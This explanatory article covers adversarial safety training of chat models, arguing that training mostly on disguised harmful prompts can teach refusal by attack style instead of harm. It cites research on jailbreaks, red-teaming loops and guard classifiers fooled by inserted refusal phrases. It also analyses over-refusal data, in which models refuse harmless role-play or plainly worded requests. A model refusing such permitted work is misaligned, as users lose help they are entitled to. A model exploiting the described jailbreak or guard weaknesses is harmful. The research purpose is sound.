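# Adversarial training that teaches a language model to spot attacks instead of harm, and how mixed training data is meant to prevent it

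## Adversarial training and the two rules it can teach

Adversarial training of a language model is a form of safety training in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. For chat models, the main target is the jailbreak, a message that uses role play, false context or some other framing to get the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial training can sharply reduce how often these attacks succeed. But if most of the training prompts that call for a refusal also look like attacks, a model can do well in training by refusing prompts that look like attacks. It may then refuse a harmless request because the framing is odd, or answer a harmful one because it is worded plainly.

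### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, whatever the text is about. Refusal comes afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts *x* with the answers *y* they want, and adjust the model's parameters θ to make those answers more probable. The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

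where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of the answer. The training set *D* joins ordinary instructions and their answers with harmful prompts and refusals. A few refusals go a long way: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a share of about 5% is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. But no term in the loss refers to harm. Any function of the prompt that yields refusals where the data has refusals will bring the loss down.

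The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that both stages at OpenAI long taught the model to either comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Rewording a request could therefore change the model's decision. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter wording asked for the same figures. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to *r = h · s*, a helpfulness score times a safety score. Both scores judge the answer and range from 0 to 1, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. This improves the grading but doesn't determine which prompts the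 model practises on. Adversarial training is largely a way of choosing those prompts.

### The adversarial training loop

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines adversarial training as finding or synthesising informative, potentially dangerous inputs, then training the model to behave well on them. In practice, developers repeat both steps because each update changes which inputs are dangerous.

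Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, built an early automatic version at Meta. An attacker model and a target model both start from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round (at first, prompts from a hand-written seed set) and writes similar ones. The target answers these, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts whose answers fall below a safety threshold go into the attacker's next training set. Answers that clear both the safety and helpfulness thresholds go into the target's training set with their prompts. Both models then train before the next round. A curt refusal can fail the helpfulness threshold; one in the paper scored 0.91 for safety and 0.27 for helpfulness, and Ge and colleagues left it out of the target's training set. In the first round the target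 gave too few good answers to learn from, so they put a safety instruction in front of the prompts to get better ones. After four rounds, the rate of violations on adversarial prompts fell by up to 84.7% against a baseline with little safety training, and helpfulness on ordinary prompts held steady.

Later versions keep this structure. *MTSA* (2025) applies it to multi-turn conversations, updating the attacker and the target alternately. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of training recipe. Each round collects attacks that succeed against the current model, tests combinations of attack source and training method in small pilot runs, and trains the best candidates at full scale. A candidate replaces the current model only if safety has improved, instruction-following has held up and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) has stayed within a limit. Across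 four models, this method cut the mean success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in training, from 86.01% to 31.45%.

That is real generalisation to a new attack, but it is weaker evidence of what the models learned than it may seem. A model that refused everything resembling an attack would also do better against X-Teaming, at least where X-Teaming's conversations resemble the attacks in training. The limit on over-refusal makes this explanation less likely for ReSI. Google DeepMind's paper raises a related doubt about whether the whole approach works, since the search may never "bottom out" in a robust model and may only protect the model against one easily found kind of adversary.

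### Four kinds of prompt, two rules

A prompt can ask for something harmful or harmless, and its wording can be plain or look like an attack. The WildJailbreak dataset, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), covers all four combinations and calls plain wording "vanilla" and disguised wording "adversarial".

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday." | "Help me ask my manager for Friday off." |
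| Disguised | The request for the fake note, inside a long role play about a character who has no rules | The same role play, around the request for help in asking for Friday off |

In each column, the request stays the same and only its form changes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which a change in surface form alone moves the model away from refusing, even though the harmful intent is the same.

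Suppose a training set contains only disguised harmful prompts, paired with refusals, and plain harmless prompts, paired with answers. The rules "refuse what is harmful" and "refuse what looks like an attack" both fit every example, so they give equally low loss and equally low error rates on any test set built the same way. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a safety training set of this kind, which takes its harmful examples from a pool of jailbreak prompts and its harmless ones from plain queries, with two harmless examples for each harmful one. The set varies its refusals across 20 templates to keep the model from overfitting to one phrase, but the larger ambiguity is in the prompts.

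The two rules lead to different responses on the other two kinds of prompt. A model that follows the rule about looks will write the fake note when asked directly, but will refuse to help with the leave request when it is framed as a role play. The first error is a safety failure that takes no skill to exploit. The second makes the model less useful to novelists, game designers and anyone else whose harmless requests come in elaborate framing.

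### Reading the rule off the refusal rates

A trained model doesn't follow either rule exactly, but its refusal rates on the four kinds of prompt show how closely it follows each. The rates in the last column below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Refuse what is harmful | Refuse what looks like an attack | Refusal rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful | refuse | refuse | 96% |
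| Plain harmful | refuse | answer | 60% |
| Disguised harmless | answer | refuse | 55% |
| Plain harmless | answer | answer | 2% |

The middle rows show that this imaginary model's refusals depend almost as much on a request's style as on its harmfulness. A developer who tested only the first and last rows would see refusal rates of 96% and 2% and conclude that the model was working well. Among disguised prompts, harm raises the refusal rate by 96 − 55 = 41 percentage points, and among plain prompts by 60 − 2 = 58. Disguise raises the rate by 96 − 60 = 36 points when the request is harmful and by 55 − 2 = 53 when it is harmless. On average, harm adds 49.5 points and disguise adds 44.5. Under the first rule alone, these averages would be 100 and 0, and under the second, 0 and 100.

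The subtraction isolates the effect of style only if the plain and disguised prompts make the same requests. If the disguised set happens to contain worse crimes, part of the 36-point difference is due to their severity. An effect is also harder to detect when rates are near 0% or 100%. The subtraction measures the model's behaviour and doesn't explain what happens inside the network.

A measured case closely resembles the invented one, except in one cell. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already safety-trained, on disguised harmful prompts that had sometimes fooled it, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. The training set contained no harmless prompts. On the WildGuardMix test set, the share of disguised harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 3.2% to 0.3%. Refusal of disguised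 harmless prompts rose from 20.2% to 80.4%, and of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32.0%. If every failed attack is counted as a refusal, which is roughly right, the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless disguised prompts shrank from about 77 points to 19, while the gap between disguised and plain harmless prompts grew from about 16 points to 48. A control model trained for as long on plain harmless prompts refused 28.4% of the disguised harmless ones, so fine-tuning alone explains little of the increase.

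The training did not make the model more likely to comply with plain harmful requests. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, the success rate fell from 1.1% to 0.1%. This is probably because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned to refuse such requests before Gupta and colleagues began, and their training then taught it to also refuse prompts that looked disguised. The rise in refusals of plain harmless prompts fits neither rule and looks like a general increase in caution.

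### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers usually report two rates instead of four, without separating disguised prompts from plain ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with. A judge model commonly decides what counts as compliance. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), an attack succeeds if the judge scores the answer above 0.5. In the invented example, the attack success rate is 4% on disguised prompts and 40% on plain ones, so a single figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of prompt was tested. The same is true of the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, which is 55% on disguised prompts and 2% on plain ones.

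*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions of ten types that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe contrasts that differ by a small edit ("kill a person"). The test needs the contrasts because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions. One of the first models tested, a Mistral model with no safety instructions, came close to answering everything. It fully refused 0.8% of the safe questions and only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 with its original standing instructions fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words.

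XSTest remains in use. For example, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) takes refusal and false-refusal prompts from the test's two halves. But every XSTest question is a single plain English sentence, so the test catches a model that refuses because of the word "kill" and can miss one that refuses because of role play. The second model could pass XSTest and still refuse the leave request when it is framed as role play. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing the test does not establish a general strength, although failing it does demonstrate a weakness.

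The choice of judge affects all these rates. The crudest method is matching key phrases. In the XSTest study, it counted GPT-4's condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with "I'm sorry". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared three trained judges with human annotators on harmless prompts, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. A judge written for false refusals scored 0.81, one written for safety tests 0.48, and WildGuard, a widely used classifier, 0.60. Gupta and colleagues used WildGuard to measure their refusal rates. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain a jump of 60 points, but differences of a few points between methods are less reliable.

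### Two meanings of "on-distribution"

The usual remedy for a model that has learned to spot attacks instead of harm is to mix "on-distribution" examples into its training. A distribution here is the range of inputs a model receives and how often it receives each kind. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, treats vulnerability to attacks as partly a mismatch of distributions, because the model faces inputs designed to deceive it after training on inputs that were not. Adversarial training closes this gap by adding attacks to the training set. On-distribution examples shift the set back towards ordinary use, which includes two quite different kinds of input.

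One is everyday harmless traffic, such as requests for recipes, code and emails to managers. A model following either rule would answer these prompts, so it cannot learn from them which rule is right. They can keep it from drifting towards refusing everything, but even that benefit is uncertain. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that with one fine-tuning method on Llama 2, adding Alpaca, a generic set of instructions and answers, sharply raised refusals of harmless prompts. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between such data and the "refusal triggers", the cues in the harmful training examples that the model has learned to associate with refusing.

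The other sense of "on-distribution" covers harmful requests worded the way ordinary users word them, like the plain request for a fake doctor's note. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. The malicious prompts in such a sample are on-distribution in this sense. The two rules give different answers for these prompts, and a model that refuses only when it detects signs of an attack will wrongly comply.

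Suppose a training set contains 1,000 disguised harmful prompts and 1,000 everyday harmless ones. A model that refuses whatever looks like an attack makes no errors on this set. If 100 of the harmless prompts are replaced with plainly worded harmful requests, it makes 100 errors. The same distinction applies to honeypots, which are constructed scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave. Adding routine work without any temptation is like adding the harmless prompts, while adding temptations that arise during routine work is like adding the plainly worded harmful requests.

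Disguised harmless prompts also separate the two rules, since they look like attacks but ask for nothing harmful, but they aren't on-distribution in either sense. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses both XSTest and WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, and calls them "non-representative of user queries". Such prompts can teach a model that an odd framing is no reason to refuse, but they don't affect whether it refuses a harmful request with no framing.

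## Why training on attacks favours the rule about style

A search for prompts that break a chat model mostly finds disguised harmful requests, because the model already refuses most of the plainly worded ones. Leaving out the requests it refuses makes sense, since a model learns little from prompts it already handles well. As a result, though, nearly every harmful prompt in the training set looks like an attack. The harmless prompts often come from an ordinary instruction dataset, where almost no prompts look like attacks.

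### Equal loss for both rules

In the extreme training set, every harmful prompt is disguised and every harmless one is plain. Let *h* be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let *s* be +1 for a disguised prompt and −1 for a plain one. Then *h* = *s* on every example, so *f(h) = f(s)* for any function *f*, and the rules about harm and style have the same loss. Adding more data of the same kind does not change this. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on the training procedure and on which features the model can easily detect.

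### A model with two features

Logistic regression is about the simplest model in which to watch this happen. It turns a score *z* into a probability of refusing, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and here the score has two parts:

$$z = w_h\,h + w_s\,(a\,s)$$

The weights *w_h* and *w_s* start at zero. The factor *a* makes the style signal stronger than the harm signal, to represent the assumption that attack style is easier to detect. Let *y* be +1 where the right answer is a refusal and −1 where it is compliance. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−*yz*)), and since *y* = *h* = *s* throughout the training set, *yz* always equals

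$$m = w_h + a\,w_s$$

All pairs of weights with the same *m* have the same loss, including (*m*, 0), which counts only harm, and (0, *m/a*), which counts only style.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input and to the remaining error, σ(−*m*):

$$\frac{dw_h}{dt} = \sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = a\,\sigma(-m)$$

The weights therefore grow in the ratio 1 to *a*. Call them *c* and *ac*. (With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a constant term would stay at zero, because the two kinds push it in opposite directions with equal force.) A plain harmful prompt has *h* = +1 and *s* = −1, so its score is

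$$z = c - a \cdot ac = c\,(1 - a^2)$$

When *a* = 2, the score is −3*c*, and the model complies. A disguised harmless prompt scores +3*c*, and the model refuses. The *a* is squared because style affects the score twice, first by making its weight grow faster and then by multiplying that weight when the model computes a score.

The table gives refusal probabilities at the point where the model assigns 99% to the right answer on every training example (*m* ≈ 4.6).

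| Strength of style, *a* | Plain harmful | Disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% |

A modest advantage for style is enough to make the model rely more on style than on harm, and further training makes this worse. If training with *a* = 2 continues until the model assigns 99.9% probability to the right answers, the chance that it refuses a plain harmful prompt falls from 6% to 1.6%, even though its accuracy on the training set was perfect all along. Only examples on which the rules about harm and style give different answers could show which rule is right.

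The lengths of the weight vectors also show why training settles on this mixture. To reach a given *m* with *a* = 2, a harm-only model needs a weight vector of length *m*, and a style-only model needs one of length *m*/2. The mixture needs a length of about 0.45*m*, the shortest possible. Gradient descent from zero moves directly toward this shortest vector.

### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

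In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of this type under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut still works on new examples from the same source as the training data, and fails only when the data change systematically.

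Their demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A three-layer, fully connected network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout, but drops to chance once the positions vary, because it has learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in those pictures determines which rule is intended. A convolutional network would not have taken the location shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use, so whether a network learns a shortcut depends on its design as well as its training data.

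In adversarial training, harm corresponds to shape and attack style to location. "Refuse what looks like an attack" is then a style shortcut, a learned rule that makes the model cautious because of how a prompt looks. Safety classifiers have a similar problem. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audits two datasets for training "guards", the models that screen other models' answers. It finds that among answers to harmful prompts, refusal phrases appear almost exclusively in those labelled unharmful. Inserting such a phrase into a harmful answer could flip a guard's verdict to unharmful, even with officially released guards.

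In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly networks can prefer simple features. They count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify well with that feature alone. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly from the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers, although a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

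The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the simplest feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of the more complex ones allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on the test set. Adversarial training, which here meant training on slightly perturbed inputs, made the networks somewhat more robust because they learned to combine several simple features where the data had them. They still ignored the complex ones.

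*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a likely mechanism. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, it soon classifies the examples that contain this feature correctly, and those examples then produce little gradient for learning the slower features. In the two-feature model, the factor σ(−*m*) shrinks the gradient in this way, falling from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 when the model assigns 99% probability to the correct training answers. A real network has to build its features before it can weight them, so a feature that detects harm in text that needs careful reading may not form until the error signal has almost gone.

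Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work showed simplicity bias on semi-synthetic datasets because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers can count the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate invented data points, but they have no such measure for a feature like "this request would help someone commit fraud".

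### What the two-feature model leaves out

The result depends on *a*. If *a* is below 1, the same skewed training set produces a model that refuses plain harmful requests, so the argument needs a reason to think that a language model can detect style more easily than harm.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) study the same quantity under the name availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature. They distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the right label. In their synthetic data, availability is partly a scaling factor like *a*. When two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one, and with a large enough gap in availability, they could prefer it even when it was less predictive. In an image version, the features were the colours of a circle and a square,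 and a standard network tended to rely on the larger shape's colour even when it was the poorer guide to the label. A jailbreak often wraps a one-sentence request in several paragraphs of role play, so style also takes up more of the input than the request does, though this is only an analogy.

They report that linear models are relatively unbiased, unlike the logistic regression above. The results differ because their two features disagreed on some training examples, and from those a linear model can learn how well each feature predicts the label, whatever its scale. In the extreme training set, harm and style never disagree, so only their scale determines which one the model relies on more. Networks with a hidden layer of nonlinear units stayed biased even on data with disagreements, and the bias grew with depth. The toy model may therefore understate the problem for real networks. A few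 plain harmful prompts in the training set would in principle be enough to teach a model to rely on harm, but a deep network might still lean towards style.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the true label and found that better predictors were more available to the model. Adversarial training sets come close to the worst case, in which style predicts the label perfectly.

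For language models, the nearest evidence concerns extractability, which researchers estimate by testing how easily a simple probe can read a feature from the model's internal states. Lovering and colleagues could predict a feature's influence after fine-tuning from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave about it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this result and concludes that RL fine-tuning also favours more extractable features. If that is right, switching from SFT to RL won't remove the preference.

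Pretraining could also help the developers. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that a model can generalise well despite a shortcut in its data if it already tends towards the intended feature, and cites work in which pretrained models coped better with such changes. A large chat model has read a great deal about crime, weapons and fraud, and may represent harm very clearly. But attack framings reuse stock phrases and personas, which makes them easy to spot. Both arguments are plausible, and the studies above compared other features, so the value of *a* for a chat model remains an assumption. It probably differs between kinds of harm, because a request for a bomb recipe is recognisable from its vocabulary, while a request for a fake doctor's note shares most of its words with a request for a real one.

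The model also simplifies in ways that could make the effect look larger or smaller than it would be in a chat model. It makes one yes-or-no decision, whereas a chat model writes an answer piece by piece. It also treats harm and style as single numbers, and it starts from zero.

### Label leaking: an early case in image classifiers

Image researchers met a close relative of the style shortcut a decade ago. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a large image classifier, Inception v3, on ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch of 32 with attacked versions. One of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's loss *J* on the true label:

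$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\right)$$

After training on this attack, the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, even though an attack should make classification harder. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on ε. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. The attack uses the true label to choose the direction of each change, so the pattern of changes carries information about the label. The network could learn to recognise that pattern because the attack takes a single, predictable step.

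Results from another network support this explanation. The researchers trained and tested it with a one-step attack that never uses the true label and instead pushes the image towards the class the network rates least likely. As expected, the network scored higher on clean images (77.3%) than on attacked ones (72.0% to 73.4%). The leak also disappeared with attacks that take many small steps, presumably because their output is more varied.

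Clean images made up half of every batch but didn't prevent the leak, probably because they contain no attack pattern, so training on them can't penalise a network for relying on one. Everyday harmless prompts have the same weakness in safety training.

The parallel with chat models is loose. In the image case, the attack procedure wrote the label into the input, whereas a role-play framing predicts harm only because of how developers collected the data. The image case still suggests a useful check. Kurakin and colleagues observe that accuracy on attacked images should never exceed accuracy on clean ones if the attack works as intended. For a chat model, the corresponding warning sign is refusing harmful requests more often when they are disguised than when they are worded plainly, like the invented model that refused 96% of disguised harmful prompts and 60% of plain ones.

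### When the model already refuses plain requests

One objection is that chat models have usually learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests before adversarial training begins. The method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* depends on those refusals. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a jailbroken version and trains the model to respond to the jailbreak as it already responds to the direct request.

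The objection is largely right about plain harmful requests, at least for kinds of harm that earlier training covered, but it doesn't settle what the model learns from the attacks.

Disguises work partly because pretraining covers far more forms of text than safety training, so a model can follow instructions in forms for which it never learned to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. Adversarial training adds some of these forms to safety training. It is meant to broaden the model's concept of harm, so that the model recognises a harmful request even inside a role play. But the model can also keep its old concept of harm and learn to treat role play itself as a sign of an attack. Either change makes the model refuse these attacks.

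*LEVI* (2024) uses linear theory to show how a model can keep an old feature while learning a new one. The model first learns to use one feature, then trains on data in which that feature is absent and another predicts the label. It keeps its weight on the old feature, so both features influence the final model. The paper is concerned with two misleading features that do damage together. In a chat model, the old feature could be a useful one that responds to plainly stated harm, and the model could learn suspicion of attack style alongside it.

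The two-feature model can be restarted from this point. Let *h* and *s* now be 1 when harm or attack style is present and 0 when it is absent, and add a constant *b* for general caution:

$$z = b + w_h\,h + w_s\,(a\,s)$$

Suppose the model already refuses plain harmful prompts and answers plain harmless ones, but also answers disguised harmful ones. Almost all the error then comes from the disguised harmful prompts. A small training step of size δ on them raises *b* and *w_h* by δ each, and *w_s* by *a*δ. The scores shift as follows.

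| Prompt | Change in score | With *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful | (2 + *a*²)δ | +6δ |
| Disguised harmless | (1 + *a*²)δ | +5δ |
| Plain harmful | 2δ | +2δ |
| Plain harmless | δ | +δ |

The model now handles plain harmful requests slightly more safely. It gets worse on disguised harmless prompts, whose scores rise five-sixths as much as those of the attacks. Gupta and colleagues measured the same pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a smaller rise in refusals of plain harmless prompts. A possible reason for that rise, based on the two-feature model, is that their training set had no harmless prompts to keep *b* low. Plain harmless prompts would have kept *b* low, but they would not have changed the weight on style because they have *s* = 0.

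Some refusals based on style occur before adversarial training starts. Gupta and colleagues sampled four answers from the original 8B model to each disguised harmless prompt, and 17.5% of the answers were refusals. They had to discard about 9% of the prompts because all four answers were refusals. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, this would happen for fewer than one prompt in a thousand. Instead, that 9% of prompts accounted for about half of all refusals. Some of these prompts may be closer to harmful than their label suggests. Otherwise, the model is responding to particular framings or words, and a single number for the effect of style is too crude.

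A model that has not already learned to refuse direct harmful requests may still learn to spot attacks instead of harm. Suppose a developer adds a new category of harm for the model to refuse, and collects examples only by attacking the model. For that category, the weight on harm starts near zero, and the model may refuse elaborate versions of a request but answer the direct one. The same could happen to a lightly trained model, or to one whose earlier refusals weaken during later fine-tuning.

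Refusal rates on familiar attacks cannot show whether a model has widened its concept of harm or only learned to refuse prompts written in the style of those attacks, because either change would produce refusals. Two other kinds of prompt can separate them. A model with a wider concept of harm would refuse a harmful request in a disguise that was absent from its training, and answer a harmless request in a disguise that was present. A model that had only learned the style would answer the first and refuse the second.

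## Experiments with models trained mainly on adversarial examples

Researchers first used adversarial examples in language tasks to correct shortcuts. *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, a short forum essay, argues that if a model has learned "a stupid heuristic", an adversary can find inputs on which it gives a different answer from the intended rule. In one of its examples, a classifier trained to detect injuries misses gunshots because almost all the injuries in its training data involved swords or knives. An adversary who tries guns will expose the mistake. But training on the examples an adversary finds can teach the model a new shortcut if they look alike and nearly all have the same label.

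### A randomised comparison of adversarial and ordinary questions

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether adversarial data makes better training data. They randomly assigned 741 people to three groups to write questions about 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model trained to answer questions by marking words in the passage. Another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model. The third had no model to fool. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and people facing a model earned 15 cents more for each question it got wrong. Because the groups were assigned at random, differences between their questions come from the presence of the model.

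For the comparison with BERT, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first set held only questions that had fooled BERT, the second held a random sample of the same writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled it, and the third held ordinary questions. The researchers fine-tuned several models on each set and tested them on adversarial questions from earlier work and on 12 other question-answering datasets. The table leaves out one of the 12, DROP, because it is itself adversarial, and averages the published scores of RoBERTa, which no writer had tried to fool. A score is the percentage of questions for which the model marked exactly the right words.

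| Training questions | 3 adversarial test sets | 11 ordinary test sets | 11 ordinary test sets, with 23,100 ordinary questions added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| Written to fool BERT, drawn at random | 33.5 | 43.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 45.7 | 48.4 |

Training on adversarial questions made RoBERTa better at adversarial questions and worse at ordinary ones. Its DROP results fit this pattern, with a score of 34.1 after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. Adding ordinary data narrowed the gaps but did not close them. RoBERTa averaged 47.4 on the ordinary tests when it trained on the 23,100 added questions alone, and including the questions that had fooled BERT lowered that average by about five points. Including them raised BERT's score, but BERT started much lower.

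One possible reason is that a training set made of BERT's mistakes contained little about dates. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that had fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at dates. The random draw, which also included questions that had failed to fool BERT, contained 103 such questions and produced a better model on every ordinary test.

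Kaushik and colleagues show that a search guided by a model's mistakes leaves out whatever the model already does well. This leaves a question-answering model short of practice with dates, and in safety training it leaves out plainly worded harmful requests. The omission is the step before a style shortcut. The question-answering result is not itself such a shortcut, because the right answer is a particular stretch of the passage, and a question's adversarial appearance doesn't reveal which stretch.

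### Twenty rounds of collection

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, found a clear benefit from adversarial data, on a different task and over a much longer run. Their models had to decide whether a claim follows from a passage. Crowd workers wrote claims about ten passages for 20 rounds, 550 claims a round, under three conditions: with no model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. The researchers tested the models on about 980 claims that they and other experts wrote with no model to fool.

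For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary claims was the most accurate. By round 20, the model trained on claims written against the updated model was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary claims, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The model trained on claims written against the fixed model also did better than the one trained on ordinary claims, but by a smaller margin.

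The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues collected questions against models that never changed, and their training sets had only three or four questions per passage. In Wallace and colleagues' study, ordinary data also gave better results when there was little data. Later in that study, each passage had around 700 training claims, and the updated model had become harder to fool, so workers had to look for new weaknesses instead of reusing old tricks. Wallace and colleagues also kept every claim that passed a check of its label, including claims that had failed to fool the model. Their data is therefore more like Kaushik and colleagues' random sample than like the set that contained only questions that fooled the model.

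The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on expert claims about the same ten passages used in training. On two outside datasets, all three final models scored about the same as the model they started from. So neither study found that adversarial data improves performance on ordinary examples from other sources. The gain came from covering a small area thoroughly, which is hard to do for everything people might ask a chat model.

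Wallace and colleagues also measured a known shortcut by training a classifier on the claims without the passages, so that it could succeed only by using telltale features of the claims. Its accuracy was 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the data written against the updated model. Adversarial collection had therefore weakened a shortcut, which was the hope expressed in the forum essay.

It could do this because workers wrote adversarial claims that followed from the passage and adversarial claims that didn't, in roughly equal numbers, so whether a claim looked adversarial revealed little about its label. A search for jailbreaks produces only prompts that the model should refuse. To reproduce the balance in Wallace and colleagues' data, developers would also have to search for harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. More varied attacks don't supply that balance by themselves.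 *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes Distributional Adversarial Training as sampling new harmful prompts and then searching for perturbations of them, which adds variety only to the harmful prompts.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to use adversarial training to make one kind of failure extremely rare. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a separate classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. The classifier had 304 million parameters and was first trained on passages of fan fiction.

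Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to be injuries. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still missed. In the third, contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word showed plausible replacements, ordered by how far each would lower the score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

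The final classifier was about twice as hard to beat. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training barely changed the classifier's performance on ordinary story text. In a test set of about 100,000 passages, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries before the training and two after it. It wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless passages before and 24.5% after. These rates are high because the researchers set a strict threshold, blocking anything that scored above about 0.2%.

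The classifier may have only learned to recognise rewritten text, which would explain why it resisted attacks better but did not change elsewhere. But it may also have become better at noticing injuries, since two misses in 2,447 left almost no room for improvement elsewhere. The time contractors took to find a failure is also ambiguous, because they tested the final classifier with the same kind of tool they had used to produce its training data. They also became less successful without the tool, which is some evidence of wider robustness, though the first round of training data also came from contractors working without it.

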